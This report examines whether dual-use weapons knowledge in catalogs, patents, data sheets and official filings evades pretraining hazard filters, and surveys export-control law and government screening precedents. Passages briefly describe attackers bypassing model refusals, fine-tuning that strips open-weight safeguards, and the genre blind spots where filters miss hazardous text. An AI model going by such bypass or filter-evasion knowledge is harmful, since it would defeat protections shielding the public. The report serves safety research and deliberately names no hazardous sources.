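# Hazardous technical knowledge in catalogs, patents and official documents used to train AI models

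## Why commercial and official text matters for training data

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, and most of the information it can produce about the world comes from its training corpus, the text it learned from. This corpus consists mainly of public web pages. Some of those pages contain dual-use knowledge, which is technical information that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm, for instance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Several developers now try to remove such pages before training.

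Besides research papers, the obvious place to look for hazardous knowledge, technical detail also fills catalogs, supplier pages, data sheets, tenders, patents, regulations and companies' regulatory filings. These are the commercial and official genres, where "genre" means the kind of document rather than its subject. We don't yet know whether dual-use knowledge in these genres gets past the filters and into models, and anyone who has to decide whether a filter is good enough needs to know.

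### How developers assemble a corpus

Most training corpora begin with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Developers clean this data and add smaller curated collections. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists open code repositories, digitized books, academic papers and encyclopedias among these collections. The largest commercial systems also use Common Crawl, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists as a dataset.

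*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI assembled the training data for its open model. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. It used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were not in English, and pages that were too short or too long or had too many symbols or too few letters. That left about 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and used small trial models to work out how much to take from each topic. The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1 percent of it, PDFs crawled mainly from academic sites 13.6 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

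Web crawlers collect tenders and parts catalogs without anyone seeking them out, and the pages stay in the training data unless a filter removes them. Filters may well remove them for reasons unrelated to hazard. The Olmo team dropped PDFs with a high share of tables or numerals, which data sheets typically have. The filters for C4, an older corpus, deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Much patent text survived because it is written in long, full sentences. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that Google's patent site contributed more text to C4 than any other website.

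Outsiders can seldom check what ended up in a given model's training corpus. Barolo writes that commercial developers may disclose the corpus's size and main sources but usually keep its detailed composition private. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, also often come without their training data.

### Why they filter before training

After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its corpus, developers usually train it further to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and a user who gets around the refusal can reach it. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

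Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can train them further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work showing that a few hundred steps of additional training, or fewer, consistently undid the available protections. Unlearning, which tries to delete the knowledge after training, has not solved the problem. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, notes that existing methods can struggle to remove harmful content fully without damaging other abilities.

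A model never learns material that has been filtered out of its training corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on one without text about dual-use biology. They tested the models on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge but is not directly dangerous. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards could withstand, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

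Chen and colleagues report a smaller effect. Their filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. Neither team worked with a model near the largest scale, so the size of the benefit for today's strongest systems is uncertain. More protection than filtering provides is probably possible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a small model actively against medical text, their test case, during pretraining. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

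The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model could search the web. Developers therefore treat filtering as one safeguard among several.

The same team suspects that filtering can remove hazardous knowledge because a scientific fact comes from a small subset of documents. Removing toxic text does not reliably make a model harder to misuse, perhaps because a tendency to be rude or compliant can arise from almost any text. If the team is right, one genre that a filter handles badly could restore much of the knowledge that the filter removed elsewhere. It could also restore nothing, if the facts in that genre are too thin or too scattered for a model to learn from.

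### The genres, and why they are so detailed

A research paper on how ventilation in a beehive affects honey yield has a hypothesis, a method, results and citations, in connected prose. A shop's page selling the same ventilated hive lists its external dimensions, the type of wood, the number of frames it holds, a part number and a delivery time. A person would recognize at once that both are about beekeeping equipment, but they share rather few words, so software that learned to spot the subject from papers might miss it on the shop's page.

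*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats (the paper's word for genre). Topic and format were nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that a page's topic gives no information about its format and 1 means that it fully determines the format. When an algorithm grouped pages by similarity without labels, the groups matched topic far more closely than format. The Olmo team used a version of this tool but sorted its web pages only by topic. A developer can therefore know a corpus's subjects in some detail and still have little idea how much of it is catalogs.

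The formats cover the commercial genres reasonably well and the official ones hardly at all:

| Genre | What it is | Closest format in Wettig and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A list of goods on offer | Content Listing |
| Supplier page | A page describing and promoting goods or services | Product Page |
| Data sheet | A product's technical properties, usually in tables | Structured Data |
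| Tender | A public invitation to bid for a contract | None of its own |
| Patent | A description of an invention and a claim to exclusive rights in it | None of its own |
| Regulation or regulatory filing | A rule, or what a company submits in order to comply with one | None of its own |

The scheme has a category for legal notices, but its examples are terms of service and privacy policies. A patent has to go into some other category, so anyone who counts pages with this tool will not see patents as a group.

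Catalogs, patents and official documents have to be detailed to serve their purpose. A seller gives specifications because a buyer who cannot tell whether a part fits will order it from someone else. In a tender, the buyer writes the specification so that all bidders price the same thing. Patent law gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time, and in return the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it. A regulator has to state what a rule covers so that people can obey and enforce it, and a company that wants approval has to document what it wants approved. All of this text is meant for readers outside the organization that wrote it, and much of it legally counts as published, which generally places it outside export control.

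Text can be detailed without containing dual-use knowledge. A beekeeper can use a hive's dimensions to check whether it will fit the stand, but they are almost no help in keeping a colony alive through the winter. How often commercial and official text in hazardous fields does contain dual-use knowledge is an empirical question.

The Olmo team found that filtering personal data out of its PDFs required taking account of the type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement can both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant to make that information public. The team therefore wrote separate rules for different types of document.

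### Toxicity, quality and hazard filters

Developers use the word "filter" for several things, and only some of them bear on weapons-relevant knowledge.

A toxicity filter removes obscene, hateful or sexual text. C4's makers discarded any document that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words. By Dodge and colleagues' count, this removed about 30 million documents and a fifth of the tokens, and it disproportionately affected text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. A page of technical specifications would pass such a filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

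A quality filter keeps text that its designers expect to improve a model's general performance. Wettig and colleagues studied one filter that rates pages by educational value and another that looks for text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations. Neither filter screens for hazard, but both change the mix of genres. The educational filter cut product pages to about 40% of their original share of the corpus, and the other cut them to about 20%. The share of academic writing rose under both. A developer may therefore reduce the share of catalogs without intending to, though a corpus of trillions of tokens can still contain a great many of them.

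Only hazard filters are designed to remove dual-use knowledge. They usually use a keyword list, a classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories), or both in sequence. O'Brien and colleagues checked every document against a keyword list and sent those with matches to a classifier for the final decision. Chen and colleagues scored each document with a classifier and removed those above a chosen threshold.

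Most leading laboratories do some basic data filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but they usually describe it too generally for readers to tell what kind of filter they use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for example, mentions safety classifiers for "harmful or sensitive content" and gives sexual material involving minors as an example. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how anyone had checked the result. Readers therefore can't tell from a general statement about filtering whether a company filters patents or product pages.

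### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Suppose a developer wants a model to be ignorant of beekeeping and tests a filter on 10,000 documents, 100 of which contain beekeeping knowledge. The filter removes 120 documents, including 90 of those 100. Recall is the share of beekeeping documents that the filter removes, which is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of removed documents that contain beekeeping knowledge, which is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. Ten beekeeping documents stay in the corpus, and the developer loses 30 harmless ones, perhaps about wasps or honey cake.

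Suppose the 100 documents are 90 research papers and 10 product pages, and the filter caught 88 of the papers and 2 of the product pages. Overall recall is still 90 percent, but recall on product pages is 20 percent, which a reader can't tell from the overall figure.

Improving one measure usually worsens the other. In the last phase of training, the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used would have removed 9.36 percent of documents on its own, but only 4.96 percent were removed when a classifier served as a second check. The classifier kept a lot of ordinary biology in the training data, at the risk of also keeping some of the target text. The choice is harder for long documents with mixed contents. If one entry in a thousand-item catalog is a problem, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that entry or remove the other 999.

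A recall figure also applies only to text similar to the test documents. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the text a classifier is used on differs from the text it was tested on. Chen and colleagues suspect that such a shift explains why the classifier that did best on their artificial test documents performed disappointingly on a real corpus.

### Three claims to test

The idea that commercial and official text is a blind spot is a hypothesis that combines three independent claims.

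1. **The text is in the corpus.** Catalogs, patents and official documents that contain dual-use knowledge survive ordinary cleaning and deduplication. Researchers can test this by counting and sampling in corpora that are open to inspection.
2. **Filters miss it.** Hazard filters have lower recall on these genres than on scientific writing. Testing this takes a labeled sample from each genre and a separate recall figure for each.
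3. **It changes what a model can do.** A model that learned from the missed text has some hazardous knowledge or ability that an otherwise identical model lacks. The direct test is to train both models and compare them.

The blind spot is a safety problem only if all three claims hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Patents could be plentiful in a corpus but contain little that a hazard filter should remove. A filter could miss most product pages in some field while the model learns the same facts from textbooks, in which case catching those pages would achieve nothing. The claims may also hold for one genre and fail for another.

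From here on, this report describes hazards only by class. It names no hazardous document, patent, supplier or product, and gives no search terms that would lead to one, because a list of what filters miss would be as useful to someone seeking that material as to a developer trying to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues took a similar precaution when they released their models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data. The omission matters little to a reader judging a filter, since that depends on the filter's recall in each genre and on how the missed text affects a model, and both can be explained using harmless subjects such as beekeeping.

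## Deciding what counts: catalogs and controlled technology in export law

Counting the hazardous documents a filter misses requires a rule for deciding which documents are hazardous. Export law has the longest record of setting such rules. Governments that restrict the export of certain goods also restrict the information needed to make them, so for decades officials have had to distinguish product descriptions from instructions for making the product.

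In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security oversees goods with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department oversees weapons and most other military items, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

### What the Commerce Department controls

The Commerce regulations apply to information only if it is "technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this term broadly as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. Technology can take any form, including drawings, photographs, tables, specifications, manuals and conversations.

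Most technology in this sense needs no license. The stricter controls apply to technology that is "required" for an item on the Commerce Control List, which names goods and often specifies how well they must perform to be covered. Technology is required only if it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Bureau illustrates this with an imaginary product that is on the list only if it runs at or above a certain frequency. With manufacturing techniques A, B and C, a factory can make a version that runs just below that frequency, and adding D and E lets it make one that reaches it. Only D and E count as required, although the factory uses all five.

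Some entries on the list have no performance figure. If an item is listed because of its military purpose, any technology peculiar to giving it that purpose counts as "required", however minor.

Some kinds of information fall outside the regulations regardless of their content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, as worded in April 2026, contains the two exclusions that matter most for catalogs and patents. Section 734.7 covers unclassified technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Its examples include subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, trade shows and websites that anyone can visit. Section 734.10 covers technology in a patent or published patent application available from any patent office. A related provision makes an exception for inventions under a government secrecy order.

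Part 734 also excludes "non-proprietary system descriptions" but doesn't define the phrase. The arms regulations describe a similar exclusion in more detail. Their definition of technical data leaves out "basic marketing information on function or purpose or general system descriptions" of military items, as well as information in the public domain. A manufacturer can therefore publicly describe what a military product is for, but needs permission to explain to foreigners how to build it.

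Other countries exempt much the same technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. The European Union's dual-use regulation has the same exemptions, but its separate note on nuclear technology omits the patent exemption. The American patent rule is worded differently, but the word "minimum" matters mainly before a patent office publishes an application, because publication puts the contents in the public domain.

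### One camera, four documents

Suppose a company makes a thermal camera that shows beekeepers, through the wall of a hive, whether a colony is still alive in winter. The control list covers thermal cameras above a certain sensitivity, and this camera is just above that limit because its sensor is treated in an unusual way. Both the camera and the list entry are invented, and real entries are more complicated. The company has four documents about the camera.

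| Document | What it contains | Controlled while confidential? | Controlled once on an open website? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | A photograph, the price, a promise that nobody need open the hive | No | No |
| Data sheet | Sensitivity, resolution, weight, voltage, size of the mounting screw | Probably not | No |
| User manual | Charging, focusing, cleaning, recalibrating | Perhaps a few pages | No |
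| Production drawings | Dimensions, tolerances, the treatment of the sensor | The sensor treatment, yes | No |

The advertisement is outside the regulations because nobody needs it to make or operate a camera. The data sheet is harder to classify. Its sensitivity figure shows that the camera is on the list, but a competitor who reads the figure still doesn't know how to achieve it. The voltage and screw size help someone install the camera, which makes them technology in the broad sense, but they are not "required" because they have nothing to do with the camera's sensitivity.

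The manual contains technology, since it explains operation and maintenance. Only the recalibration pages could be "required" technology, and only if they explain how to bring an ordinary sensor up to the listed sensitivity. Instructions to point the camera at a wall and press a button are not responsible for that sensitivity. The wording of the list entry also matters, because the Bureau defines "use" as six activities together, from operation to refurbishing, and an entry can name just some of them.

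The drawings of the sensor treatment correspond to techniques D and E, but the drawings of the plastic case do not, because the case would fit a less sensitive camera equally well. While the company keeps the sensor drawings private, it may need a license to email them abroad or to show them to a foreign engineer in its American office, which the regulations treat as an export to that engineer's country. Whether it needs one depends on the destination and the recipient.

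Every row of the table has the same entry in the last column. If the company puts the sensor drawings on its public website, they become published technology, but publication doesn't change how much a competitor can learn from them. If the company describes the treatment in a patent, section 734.10 applies.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use export law to label training data. A training corpus is mostly public web pages, so nearly everything in it is likely to count as published under the law. An auditor who applied the whole legal test would therefore clear both the advertisement and the sensor drawings. Only the part of the test that concerns content is useful for labeling.

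### The $15,000 handbook

Whether information counted as published used to depend partly on its price. Until 2016 the Commerce regulations included a supplement of questions and answers. In the 2001 edition, the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) considered whether the regulations covered the sale of handbooks by a firm that advised on building chip factories. The firm sold its clients detailed handbooks on design and manufacturing, which cost about $500 each to publish and sold for about $15,000.

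The official answer was yes, because the price was above the cost of reproduction and distribution. The firm would need a license or an exception to export a copy. But under another answer in the same supplement, technology in a library open to the public was outside the regulations even if the seller charged more than cost. By that reasoning, putting a copy of the handbook in a public library would have removed its contents from control, whatever the clients had paid.

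The handbook question was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) introduced the present definition. The agency said the new definition had the same scope as the old one and a simpler structure, but the text no longer includes the price test. Information available by subscription now counts as published if anyone who wants it can obtain or buy it without restriction. The agency also published answers to frequently asked questions, likewise titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), and the section on published technology does not mention a handbook.

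Under the current wording, a high price alone would probably not keep the handbook under export control. Its status would depend on whether the firm sells to anyone who asks or only to chosen clients, and on whether buyers may pass on what they learn. A confidentiality agreement would count as a restriction for this purpose, but copyright doesn't. Some doubt remains because the agency said it was not changing the scope. It also kept a version of the price test for conferences, where the fee should be reasonably related to the cost of the event.

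An engineer would have learned the same things from the handbook whether it cost $500, cost $15,000 or was free in a library. Its legal status changed with the terms of sale, which a classifier given only the text has no access to.

### Why the law exempts these genres

One reason is free speech. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 blog essay, compares section 734.7 with a similar exemption in American sanctions law and says both broadly express First Amendment values of free access to information. If a government required a license to publish a technical article, it would be deciding in advance what people may print.

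Trade is another reason to exempt published information. If a camera company needed permission before a foreign customer could read its data sheet, it would sell few cameras abroad, and the customer would buy from a competitor in a country with looser rules. Patent systems depend on disclosure, so a patent that only citizens could read would defeat much of their purpose. The Bureau said one aim of its 2016 rule was to reduce unnecessary burdens on exporters.

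Controlling information that is already public also achieves little. A license requirement obliges exporters to ask permission before sending something, but readers abroad can copy a page from an open website without asking anyone. Punishing the next person who emails that page therefore protects very little.

All three reasons concern the drawbacks and limits of control, and none depends on the information being safe. Part 734 begins with a caution that it describes how far the government has chosen to use its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. In 2016 the Bureau rejected a commenter's view that the government could restrict research it had funded only by classifying it, replying that it could control unclassified technology too.

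The exceptions support the same conclusion. Some published encryption software remains subject to the regulations, and so do files on the internet that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm. Officials evidently did not think that posting these files made them harmless. Under the encryption rule, a printed book of source code is not subject to the regulations, but the same code in electronic form can be.

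### Does exempt mean harmless?

The 2016 questions and answers give good reason to think that the Bureau of Industry and Security does not assume that exempt information is harmless. In one, a professor wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished research on advanced materials. The bureau replies that the professor probably needs no license if the work is fundamental research, which the regulations exempt because scientists ordinarily publish the results. It then warns the professor to assume that the visitor "will be debriefed later about anything of potential military value". In the 2001 version, the agency went further and offered to put professors in touch with government scientists if they feared that a permitted conversation might jeopardize American security.

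Another question concerns a doctoral thesis that doesn't qualify as fundamental research and covers technology that needs a license for every country except Canada. The author can send a copy to a colleague abroad without a license if the thesis is readily available in the university library, but may need one if it is kept somewhere less accessible on campus.

Publishing can itself create the exemption. According to the Bureau's answers, the regulations do not cover technology made public "by the transaction in question", so a scientist may send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without first asking permission. If researchers hold back one method because they think it dangerous, however, that method comes under the regulations while the rest of the paper stays out. In that case the law does control the hazardous part, but only because the researchers had already recognized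 the danger and withheld the method.

Commenters raised this problem when the Bureau was revising the definition. One called publication by internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the material to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. A third pointed out that the definition didn't address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau agreed with the last point and said that other laws dealt with it, but confirmed that published technology is not subject to the regulations.

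Companies usually keep their most valuable production methods secret, governments classify some information, and researchers sometimes censor themselves. Public text that is exempt from export controls is therefore probably less hazardous, on average, than manufacturers' confidential documents. But the exemption covers nearly all public documents, so it can't help someone checking a hazard filter tell one from another. Patents are the clearest case, because patent law requires inventors to disclose information close to the kind that would be controlled in an unpublished drawing.

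It also doesn't follow that a controlled technology is hazardous. The Commerce Department's reasons for control include chemical and biological weapons and nuclear proliferation, but also crime control, regional stability and short supply. The invented camera could be on the list because it would help an army see at night, and a filter aimed at mass-casualty weapons wouldn't need to remove the camera's manual.

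An auditor can still borrow the distinction between describing a product and enabling someone to make or use it. It separates the advertisement from the sensor drawings, and it works on any genre. It needs one change before it can become a labeling rule, because "required" technology covers only the step that takes a competent manufacturer over a performance threshold. A novice might gain more from the ordinary techniques A, B and C, which the legal definition leaves out, than from D and E.

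### Models trained on published text

Since 2025 the Commerce Department has twice tried to apply export controls to AI models. Neither control depended on whether the training text was published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the first attempt in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added a control on the weights, or learned parameters, of certain advanced models. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* that the rule excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. These exclusions resemble the one for published technology, but they depended on whether the weights were available, so a company could train a closed model entirely on exempt catalogs and patents and still need a license to export it.

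The rule did not last, though its exact status is unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay dates the rule's rescission to May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. A provision on foreign-made weights was still in the printed regulations in April 2026.

In the second attempt, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Officials worried that users could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement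 for Mythos. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Lawyers disagreed about what, if anything, Anthropic had been exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered three possibilities: the weights, access to the running model, and the model's answers. Rozenshtein thought the weights were the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees.

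Access is harder to fit into the rules. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought it lacked that power. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the Bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone does not "release" technology. Commerce might answer that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the replies. The essay responds that people can also, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes that version.

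The essay also suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out", because it exempts widely disseminated software. This argument seems weak when customers can question a model but can't download it or pass it on, and would be much stronger for an open-weight model.

The export-law question closest to hazardous training text is whether a model's answers count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein argues that they might, since the definition covers any information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Unlike the weights, the answers do reach the user. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the June order named the models but did not mention particular outputs or say which controlled goods those outputs would help anyone make. Mayer Brown similarly notes that the order did not identify any item for which the models were "required". Both objections are about how officials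 wrote this order, so an order that specified outputs and goods might avoid them.

If a model asked how to make the beekeeper's camera repeats a paragraph from a published patent, the paragraph is still published and the exclusion should still apply. But the model might instead combine facts from a patent, two data sheets and a supplier's page into a complete procedure for treating the sensor that nobody has written down. Section 734.7 exempts technology that someone has made available to the public, and nobody has made that procedure available. On that reading, a model trained only on exempt text could produce controlled technology. One could reply that every fact in the procedure was public and a patient engineer could have put them together. Rozenshtein, Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay do not address this case, and the June order does not settle it because it did not mention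 outputs.

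## What governments learned from screening listings and withdrawing documents

Deciding what is controlled is hard even with one camera and four documents. Officials also have to find controlled items among millions of ordinary ones. Customs officers search shipping records, the patent office searches applications, and after 2001 American agencies searched their own websites. A hazard filter similarly has to pick out a few sensitive documents from text that people wrote for other purposes.

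### Customs codes and control lists

Customs offices set tariffs using codes from the Harmonized System, an international scheme for classifying goods. These codes rarely show whether an item is on a control list, which makes screening harder. *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* (Nelson, 2020) explains that the Harmonized System starts from an industrial sector and divides it into ever narrower kinds of goods. A control list also considers what an item does and how well it performs, and customs codes almost never mention performance.

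The beekeeper's thermal camera would probably have the same customs code as a cheaper camera just under the sensitivity limit, so that code would cover both listed and unlisted goods. If the company also sells the sensor as a spare part and inside a larger hive monitor, those products may have two other codes, which would spread one list entry over several codes.

Governments publish tables that link customs codes to export control lists, but they treat the tables as guides. Chatelus and Heine (2016), in *Rating Correlations Between Customs Codes and Export Control Lists*, rated part of the European Union's table and concluded that the two systems differ in "scope, philosophy, content, and objectives". The World Customs Organization says its table, *Correlations between the HS and international conventions*, is a reference and does not record classification decisions. In its guidance on EU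 sanctions, the Government of Slovenia tells exporters that an item may be controlled even if its customs code appears nowhere in the sanctions regulation, because control depends on the technical description. Shippers also choose their own codes, with little oversight, and sometimes choose the wrong ones.

Another problem with using control lists as a source of labels is that an item's absence from a list is weak evidence that it is harmless. Governments can take an item off a list because it has become too common to control, a point Nelson cites from Chatelus and Heine.

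### Software that classifies goods

Nelson proposes training a separate model for each listed item on past export declarations, using the quantity, weight, value, customs code and destination of each shipment. The models would be random forests, which take the majority answer from many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Nelson did not test this on real declarations, so its error rate is unknown.

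Listed goods are rare. In 2018 the United States exported about $1.7 trillion of goods, and only 2.7 percent of that value left under a government license. If the same share holds for the number of shipments, a model that labeled every shipment unlisted would be right 97.3 percent of the time but find no listed goods. A better model might flag 90 percent of the listed shipments and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 shipments, it would correctly flag 243 and wrongly flag 973, so only 20 percent of the flagged shipments would be listed.

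Nelson would add artificial examples of the rare class until the two classes were equal in size, to help the model learn. Balancing the classes is reasonable for training but would be misleading in a test. The same model would have a precision of 90 percent on a test set that was half listed goods. Readers of a precision figure for a hazard filter need to know how common hazardous documents were in the test.

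Language models can classify goods from their descriptions. *ATLAS* (2025) tested them on assigning American customs codes to goods described in official rulings, and the best model got the whole code right for 40 percent of 200 rulings. Newer models would probably do better, since that result is more than a year old. Everyday goods may also be easier, because companies tend to ask for rulings on goods that are hard to classify. But customs codes are tariff categories, so even assigning every code correctly would not identify which goods were controlled.

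The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested how well language models classify items under the Commerce Control List. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, it called the first results promising, said the models still needed testing on more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items, and recommended a government pilot. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built a tool for the same task, described in *Assisted Export Control Compliance*. Several AI agents help a specialist, who stays involved throughout, decide whether a product meets the technical specifications of any entry.

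Screening pictures has similar limits. Researchers at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020) trained image classifiers to recognize dual-use equipment and presented them as a supplementary tool. They thought full automation was unlikely because of the criteria for controlling goods. For example, a photograph of the beekeeper's camera doesn't show how sensitive the camera is.

### What a description leaves out

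Even a perfect classifier of descriptions could not determine whether an official should allow a sale, because that also depends on who is buying and why. One of the more successful screening projects relied mainly on information about who was trading with whom. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative to analyze public trade records. In *Signals in the Noise* (2021), C4ADS reports that applying machine learning to more than four million records produced 50 new leads. During the two-year project, the US government added at least ten of the entities the project had identified to an export control list.

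Those ten suggest that the method finds real cases, but its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many cases the records contained. In *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*, Kramer reports that Edwin Lyman, a physicist outside the project, said it was not clear that the benefits outweighed the costs or that the technology was ready for wide use.

A filter for training data has to judge a document by its contents alone, because there is no buyer to check and anyone who can use the model may benefit from what it learned. The filter sometimes has more information than a customs officer, because a full data sheet states the performance figures that a customs description leaves out. When a catalog entry gives only a name, a part number and a price, a classifier can tell what kind of product is for sale but often not whether it is the version of concern.

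### Patent secrecy orders

Export controls do not apply to a patent once it is published, so the US government screens applications before publishing them. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security. While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can request any number of renewals.

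Patent secrecy orders come in three kinds. One lets the applicant use the technical data fairly widely and file in certain other countries, but bars any disclosure that would be an unlawful export. Another requires the applicant to treat classified data like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers the remaining cases.

Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, gives the patent office's figures for fiscal years, which end on September 30:

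| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

Most of the orders in force are renewals, so the last column is a poor guide to how many applications the screen stops in a year. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts that number at about 50 out of 600,000, which fits 2020 but is far below the 356 orders of 2024. The 2024 figure is still only about one application in 1,700.

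A published American patent has passed this screen, but it is hard to say how strongly that suggests the patent is harmless, because the criteria are secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that patent office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant agency. A 1971 version of the list became public through a freedom of information request. It included inflatable boats and a catch-all entry for weapons systems with any component that would produce "a unique result or results". The government has released later versions almost entirely blacked out, so the public can't know the real scope of invention secrecy (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

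Most orders also cover inventions by government employees or contractors. An agency often knows about these inventions before anyone applies for a patent, so the orders are weak evidence of how well the screen works on applications from inventors the government doesn't know. New orders on private inventors went from 29 to 1 to 25 to 0 in four years. In the low years, few private applications may have been sensitive, or the screen may have missed some. An outsider cannot calculate from these figures what share of sensitive applications the screen catches.

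Some inventions are public before screening starts. American patent law lets inventors disclose an invention and still apply for a patent within a limited time. Nestor argues that a 2013 change that extended this allowance for disclosures abroad made secrecy orders less effective. An order can stop the inventor from disclosing more, but it can't retrieve a paper or product page that a web crawler has already copied.

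The government is also slow to lift orders. From 2020 to 2024 it imposed 674 and lifted 81. An inventor can petition against an order, but the patent office forwards the petition to the defense agency concerned, and Nestor points out that applicants may not know why their invention was selected. In an earlier notice, also titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office expected about five petitions a year to rescind an order. So few petitions could mean that the orders are well chosen or that inventors see no point in objecting. A hazard filter's mistakes are even less likely to be corrected, because the author of a wrongly removed page never learns that it was removed.

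### The withdrawals after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal agencies restricted public access to maps, images and other geographic information that they feared terrorists might use. They took some of it off the web and put some behind passwords. RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004) reports that officials made these decisions under time pressure and with little guidance from above. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, also from RAND, recounts that in the following years officials struggled to distinguish information that might be sensitive from information that really was.

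The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked RAND to study the problem. The team first worked out what an attacker would need to know, then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published geographic information. It chose 629 of their datasets that looked especially likely to be sensitive and applied two tests to them.

The first test was whether the information would be useful for choosing or planning an attack. Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets, at most 37, passed. The second was whether the information was unique, meaning that an attacker could not get much the same information elsewhere. Fewer than 1 percent, at most six, were both useful and unique. RAND found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. The team also identified more than 300 sources outside the federal government with similar information, as RAND reported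 in *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004).

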